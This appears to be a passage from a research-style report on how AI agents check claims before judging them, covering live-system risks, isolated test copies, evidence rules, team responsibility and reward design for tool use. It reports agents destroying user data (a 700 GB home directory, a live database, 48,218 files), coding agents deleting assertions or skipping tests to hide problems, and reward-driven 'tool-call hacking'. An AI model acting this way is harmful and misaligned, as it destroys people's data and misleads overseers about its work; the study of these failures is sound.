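A check on a live system can change its data, slow it down for its users or reach people who have nothing to do with it, as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test did. The rule should include these risks as costs. Suppose the engineer in the backup example could overwrite the live database with the old data by mistake, at a loss of $500,000. If the chance of this is one in 1,000, it adds $500 to the expected cost of the trial, which is still worth running. If the chance is one in 250, it adds $2,000, and the trial is no longer worth running.

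A developer named Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB of files to a safety test in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Guillemot had asked Claude to write a script to delete temporary files left by AI agents, and Claude decided to test whether the script was safe. 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026) explains that the test correctly identified Guillemot's home directory as something the script must not delete, and passed. The files were lost when the test's clean-up step reused the variable that still held the home directory's location.

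The test result was correct, but the code around the test caused the damage. A reviewer who had read that code first might have noticed the reused variable. Reading a check before running it is a small effort compared with the possible loss, especially if the check includes a command that deletes files.

Reviewers commonly limit the risks of probing a live system by using only *read-only queries*, which retrieve data without changing it. Using an account without write permission is safer than telling the reviewer not to write, because it also prevents accidental writes. Even then, a large query can slow a busy database, and some requests that look harmless have side effects, such as sending an email to a customer.

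Reviewers can also get permission from whoever owns the system. The owner may know that a certain server controls something important, and can choose a time when few people are using the system. But the owner can't consent for outsiders, so a test that might reach them needs technical barriers as well.

The third option is to test an isolated copy. Xu and Wu ran every saved check in a fresh container, so nothing left over from one check could affect the next. This works only if the copy is separate and the agent knows whether it is using the copy or the live system. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data.

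In another case, a test environment contained links to live files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that an agent was rebuilding the environment when it mistook the links for ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* gives the exact count as 48,218. The story comes from the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. Running the agent from an account with no access to the live folder would have prevented the loss, whether or not the agent understood the links.

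### When the copy no longer matches

The more thoroughly someone isolates a copy, the more it may differ from the original. Cutting the links to live files makes the copy safer, but a program that needs those files may then fail for a reason unrelated to the claim. Missing software can cause the same problem. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 15% to 34% of the test runs that the commercial agents made after their first edit ended in environment errors, so those runs were little help in judging the repair.

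A copy that works can be more misleading than one that fails. Its database may hold a few hundred invented customers where the real one has millions, so a slow query seems fast. The tester's account may have privileges that ordinary users lack. A trial restore may succeed because the test machine has the key to the backup, when the only other copy of the key is on the server the backup is meant to replace.

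Copies also go out of date. A container preserves the software as it was when the container was built, while the live system's software and settings keep changing. Xu and Wu could rely on their containers because they were studying fixed versions of the code, and only 15 of the passing checks gave a different result when repeated on the same version. A reviewer of a system in use today has to compare the copy with the live system, starting with whatever the claim depends on. For a claim about a website's permissions, that may take only a read-only query for the live system's current rules.

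## How agents can be taught to check before they judge

Agents already run many checks, but in Xu and Wu's study, nearly half of the checks that passed on an agent's repair would also have passed on the faulty code. An agent therefore has to learn to choose checks that could change its verdict, and to admit when it hasn't run one. Developers can encourage this through prompts, rules in the surrounding software, the division of work among agents, or training, which takes the most effort.

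### Asking for evidence and a possible refutation

The cheapest step is to change what a finding must contain. A reviewing agent could have to state the evidence for each finding and an observation that would show it to be wrong. For the first Django patch, a finding might read:

- Claim: Patch 1 crashes for every date.
- Evidence: *dateformat.py* defines its own `format`, which expects a date and receives a number.
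- Refuted if: the patched method returns "76" for a date in the year 476.

The last line gives the next person a check to run. An agent that can't fill it in may have a complaint about style or a claim too vague to test.

Researchers have tried asking for evidence. Ugare and Chandra's certificate reduced false alarms, and CrossAudit, the auditing system that Dong studied, follows the rule that "the model names its evidence, and code verifies it". In its science setting, a program checks that quantities have units and that a calculation reported as having converged meets its own threshold. Nobody seems to have measured whether asking for a refuting observation improves verdicts. Instructions can also have unwanted effects. Adding one sentence made Dong's auditor flag far more programs, both defective and correct.

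An agent can make up its evidence too. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that reports finding three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three messages, and that they were about the deadline. If the software that runs the tool keeps its own record of the call, the user can verify the first two points, but someone still has to read the emails to verify the third.

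A prompt can also tell the agent how likely it is to be wrong. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 100 versions of their puzzle about a prize hidden in a box. The model followed the best strategy in 94% of them when the prompt stated how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 23% when it didn't. Stating the odds helped much less when the researchers switched off the model's extended reasoning.

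### Rules that software enforces

A rule built into the software around an agent applies even if the agent ignores its instructions. In CrossAudit, ordinary programs run fixed checks before the auditing model reads anything. If a check fails, the system blocks the change regardless of the model's verdict. If only the model reports a problem, its finding counts as raised, and the project's settings determine whether it blocks the change or goes to a person.

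A stricter rule would never let a raised finding block a change by itself. Going by the rough estimate for Dong's short programs, this would stop most false alarms from blocking work but also let some real defects through. Dong did not compare the two settings directly.

The agent that wrote the code might remove the evidence of a problem instead of fixing the problem. CrossAudit gives the agent three rounds of revision by default, and alerts the auditor if a revision deletes an assertion, skips a test or adds a catch-all error handler.

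Another useful rule is to give no credit to a test that passes both with and without the repair. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* by running each of an agent's tests on the repaired code and again with the repair removed. They combined this with a search over different places and ways to make the repair, and solved 52.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Making eight attempts at each issue solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. The search may account for some of the gain.

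Asking the agent to review its own work did not help. When the same model could audit and revise its patch up to three times, it solved 36.8% of the issues, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt, and used more than four times as many steps. It left the patch unchanged in roughly four out of five audits.

### Making one agent responsible

Dividing work among several agents can reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

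In each team, a manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs scored about 59 points lower than those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

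Nobody in these teams was assigned to run the whole program on patient records. Based on a model's reading of the transcripts, teams did so less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed.

A single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, averaged over the models. This advantage fell to 18 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, to 17 after they also adjusted for whether anyone had noticed harm, and to 4 after they added whether anyone had tried to fix the harm. More testing would therefore close only part of the gap, because some agents saw a problem and treated it as someone else's job.

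The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file. Together these measures raised the safety score 32 points above that of an ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points, though the effect varied between models. The specification alone added 15, but teams that had it didn't test more often, so it probably just made them more cautious.

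Having agents approve each other's parts did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably help either. A team of reviewing agents might do better if one of them has to run the whole system and can act on what it finds.

All the agents were Claude models. A program can also raise this safety score by treating more patients at a higher cost. The study is therefore better evidence about which agents check than about how to reach accurate verdicts.

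### Training first without execution, then with it

In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents in two stages by having them imitate a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

In the first stage, SWE-Zero, the larger model worked on pull requests in an environment where it could read and edit files but not run the project's code. It tried to run code in 35% of its attempts, and the researchers discarded those. After further filtering, they kept 300,000 records covering 150,000 pull requests. In the second stage, SWE-Hero, the larger model could run tests in working environments. This stage had only about 13,000 records because few of the tasks came with a working environment.

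These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified issues that the trained agents resolved:

| Model size | After SWE-Zero | After SWE-Hero |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 46.8% | 52.7% |
| 14 billion weights | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| 32 billion weights | 57.5% | 62.2% |

When the largest SWE-Hero agent could not run code, it resolved 57.7% of issues, almost the same as after the first stage. The second stage therefore seems to have taught it to use code execution, while its ability to solve issues by reading stayed about the same.

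A 32-billion-parameter model that skipped the first stage resolved 55.7%. On a benchmark of issues in several programming languages, it resolved 30.8%, compared with 44.1% for the model trained with the full recipe. But it had also learned from far fewer examples, so these results don't show that reading has to come first.

Ludwig and colleagues also tested three larger models, which scored 10 to 14 points higher when they could run code. Lin and colleagues had found that running code made almost no difference for Claude Code and Codex. The two studies used different models with different software around them, so the value of execution may depend a lot on the agent.

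SWE-Hero trains an agent to imitate a larger model that was instructed to write tests before every repair and to verify the result afterwards. The agent therefore learns a fixed routine and gets little practice in deciding whether a test is worth running.

### Judges that learn to use tools

Reinforcement learning can give an agent that practice. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train TIR-Judge, a model that compares answers and can run Python code before it decides. The reward was:

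reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

C is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. V is 1 if the output has the required format and the judge's code runs without errors in at most three calls. A right verdict earns a reward of 1 if V is 1 and 0.1 if V is 0, while a wrong verdict earns nothing either way. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, V is 1 only if the judge runs no code.

In one example, a model had to choose between two letters that were supposed to be entirely in capitals and contain the character O at least 40 times. The untrained model counted by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the wrong letter. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code, counted 58 and 60, and found that the second letter contained lower-case text.

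Access to the tool was not enough without training. On a benchmark of answers that are clearly right or wrong, Qwen3-8B chose the better of two answers 65.5% of the time without the tool and 65.7% with it. After training, it reached 75.7%. When the model scored each answer separately, the tool alone lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%, and training raised it to 70.3%. A judge trained on the same data without the tool did slightly better than the one trained with it on chat and safety questions, where there is less to calculate.

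Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a judge to look up evidence for long answers on general, scientific and medical subjects. Training rewarded the choice of suitable tools only if the final verdict was right. The trained judge picked the better answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a judge trained on the same data without tools.

That gap may overstate the benefit. The same model wrote the better answers with a source document and the worse ones without it, so the judge could have learned to recognise the difference in style. On two outside benchmarks, the judge averaged 78.5%, only slightly above the 78.1% of an earlier judge without tools.

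### Reviewers that learn to write revealing tests

A judge of code can also learn to find an input that exposes a bug. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, gave a model a programming problem and two candidate solutions. The model could run both while searching for an input that made their outputs differ. It received a reward of 1 if it found one, 0 if the outputs were the same, and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules.

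To choose among many solutions, the researchers ran them all on the resulting inputs and favoured those whose outputs agreed with the largest group. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a solution picked at random from 64 was correct 62.8% of the time. Voting on randomly generated inputs raised this to 70.2%, and using the trained model's inputs raised it to 74.5%. The trained model was also better at this than an untrained model more than seven times its size.

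The method has no oracle to supply the correct output. If only one answer is valid, a difference between two outputs proves that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. The vote fails if most of the solutions share a mistake.

Mohsin and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests as an oracle during training. Their agent wrote a repair and a test for it, and other programs made faulty variants of the repair. The agent earned the largest part of its reward for a correct repair. It earned more for each faulty variant its test caught, with a bonus for catching them all, and lost points if its test accepted a wrong repair or rejected a right one. Only a failed assertion, not a crash, counted as catching a variant.

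They then measured how well the agents' tests judged a fixed set of repairs:

| Training | Wrong repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for correct repairs only | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Imitation, then reward for repairs and tests | 87.4% | 80.0% |

The agent also accepted more of the correct repairs, so it had not simply become stricter. Its own repairs improved too. On 270 issues left out of training, its first attempt was right 43.0% of the time, up from 35.2% after imitation alone.

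The tests worked less well on unfamiliar mistakes. They rejected 91% of faults of the kinds used in training, but only 74% of wrong repairs that other models had produced naturally. The median test contained no assertions before any training and 11 afterwards.

### When running something earns points

A simpler scheme would reward the agent whenever it runs a check. The agent would then probably run checks just to get the reward, and experiments with other tools have produced several versions of this problem.

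*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that was rewarded for making the tool calls it should have made but not penalised for extra ones. It made an average of 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 would have been enough. Half of the calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of cases it used up its budget without giving an answer. Adding a penalty for extra calls to the reward prevented this.

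A reward can also discourage tool use. An early reward for the image-reasoning model in *S1-VL* (2026) gave full marks for tool use even when the model made no calls, and the model learned never to use a tool. The developers then gave full marks for exactly one call and less for each further call. This restored tool use, but a reviewer trained with the same reward might make one superficial check every time.

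Small bonuses for tool use can also cause problems. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that a bonus for successful tool use led an image model toward using tools on every question, with only marginal gains in accuracy. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool increased both helpful and harmful tool calls.

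An agent can pick up a bad habit even without a bonus. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on mathematics problems and on factual questions, which often called for a web search. They put a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number on the factual questions only. When they put the tag on school mathematics problems, the agent's rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Its accuracy hardly changed, so someone who looked only at the answers would have missed the problem. The habit disappeared when the researchers deducted 0.5 for every call that another model judged unnecessary.

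A code reviewer could learn a similar shortcut, such as running a test whenever a patch mentions security. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for this general kind of failure, in which research agents satisfy the reward without making real use of their tools.

### Learning what a check is worth

Rewarding only correct answers, and reducing the reward for each check, avoids the worst of these problems but may still produce a fixed habit. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about data files without knowing their format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the columns. The agent could run a test that revealed one feature of the format, run its code, or answer. Each test or code run reduced the reward it could earn. The filename gave a clue to the format.

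Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that was right 99.7% of the time but always ran a test before trying its code, regardless of the penalties for each action. In a second version, a small separate model estimated the format from the filename, and the prompt included its probabilities. The trained agent then began to decide when to test based on the penalties, and its average reward rose slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

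Asking an agent how sure it is doesn't solve the problem by itself. On a set of factual questions, the average gap between one model's stated confidence and its accuracy was about 62 percentage points. The gap fell to about 3 points after researchers adjusted the stated confidence using questions with known answers.

### A training environment with unreliable documents

A reviewer of a deployed system also has to learn when to distrust documents. *StateWise* (2026), a paper on the records agents keep between tasks, points out that an authentic record can become outdated as its environment changes. The training environment proposed below combines this problem with a penalty for each check.

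Each exercise would simulate a small company with manuals, configuration files, logs and a running system. The agent has to judge a claim such as "contractors cannot read the payroll table". The manual may support the claim, but someone may have changed the permissions since. The environment's designer knows the real permissions, so a program can score the verdict without relying on a model's opinion:

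reward = 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one − the price of any checks

If the documents in training were always right, checking would only lower the agent's score. The agent would learn to trust documents, score perfectly in training, and then accept outdated manuals in real use. If the documents were always wrong, it would learn to answer yes-or-no questions with the opposite of what the manual implied, again without checking. For questions with many possible answers, it would learn to ignore the documents and check every time.

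A fixed mixture would not be enough either. Suppose 30% of the documents are wrong, nothing indicates which ones, and checking always reveals the truth but lowers the score by 0.1. The agent would average 0.9 if it always checked and 0.7 if it never did, so it would learn to check every time.

Both the reliability of the documents and the price of a check therefore have to vary, and the agent needs realistic clues, such as the date of a manual or a log entry that shows a later change. Suppose half the documents are recent and 5% of those are wrong, while 40% of the old ones are wrong. These would be the average rewards:

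| Policy | Check costs 0.1 | Check costs 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Always check | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Check whenever the document is old | 0.925 | 0.725 | 0.825 |
| Check old documents only when it is cheap | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.850 |

The best policy scores only 0.025 higher than the next best, so an agent might need many exercises to learn it. If every check carried a penalty of 0.1, the agent would have no reason to consider the penalty.

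Training should include some useless checks. A test copy might still have the permissions described in the manual, and a status page might show "OK" whatever happens. These checks would carry a penalty and never improve the verdict, so the agent would have a reason to avoid them. A check that damages the live system should carry a larger penalty than a wrong verdict.

The agent should also be able to answer "unconfirmed". If that answer earned 0.55 points, it would be the best choice only when the agent was less than 55% sure either way and had no check worth running. The software could log every check and deduct points when the agent calls a finding confirmed without having run a check.

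### Measuring success on new cases

Test cases should come in pairs with the same documents and the same yes-or-no question, but with different facts in the running system, so that the correct answer differs. An agent that relies on the documents will give the same answer both times and be right only once. The share of pairs in which both answers are right shows how often the agent's verdict follows the facts.

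The evaluator can also use the pairs to find out whether each of the agent's checks was informative, by repeating it in the other half of the pair. If the result is the same in both halves, the check could not have helped settle the question.

To test whether the agent takes the penalty for checking into account, the evaluator can repeat a case with different penalties and see whether the agent checks less often as the penalty rises. Since the odds and penalties are known, the evaluator can also work out the best action and count how often the agent takes it, as Ding and colleagues did with their puzzle. If they had measured only accuracy, their agent with the fixed habit would have looked nearly perfect. The evaluator can also add and remove a meaningless tag, as Yang and colleagues did, to see whether the agent is responding to the wording instead of the need for a check.

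The agent should earn a higher average reward than simple policies such as "always check" and "check old documents". Its scores on new companies, new types of document and new reasons for a mismatch also need to be reported separately, because an overall average could hide a drop like the one from 91% to 74% in Mohsin and colleagues' study.

An agent may still learn quirks of the simulation, so the last test should use real systems whose owners have already established which documents are out of date. Some of these systems should have documents that are entirely correct.
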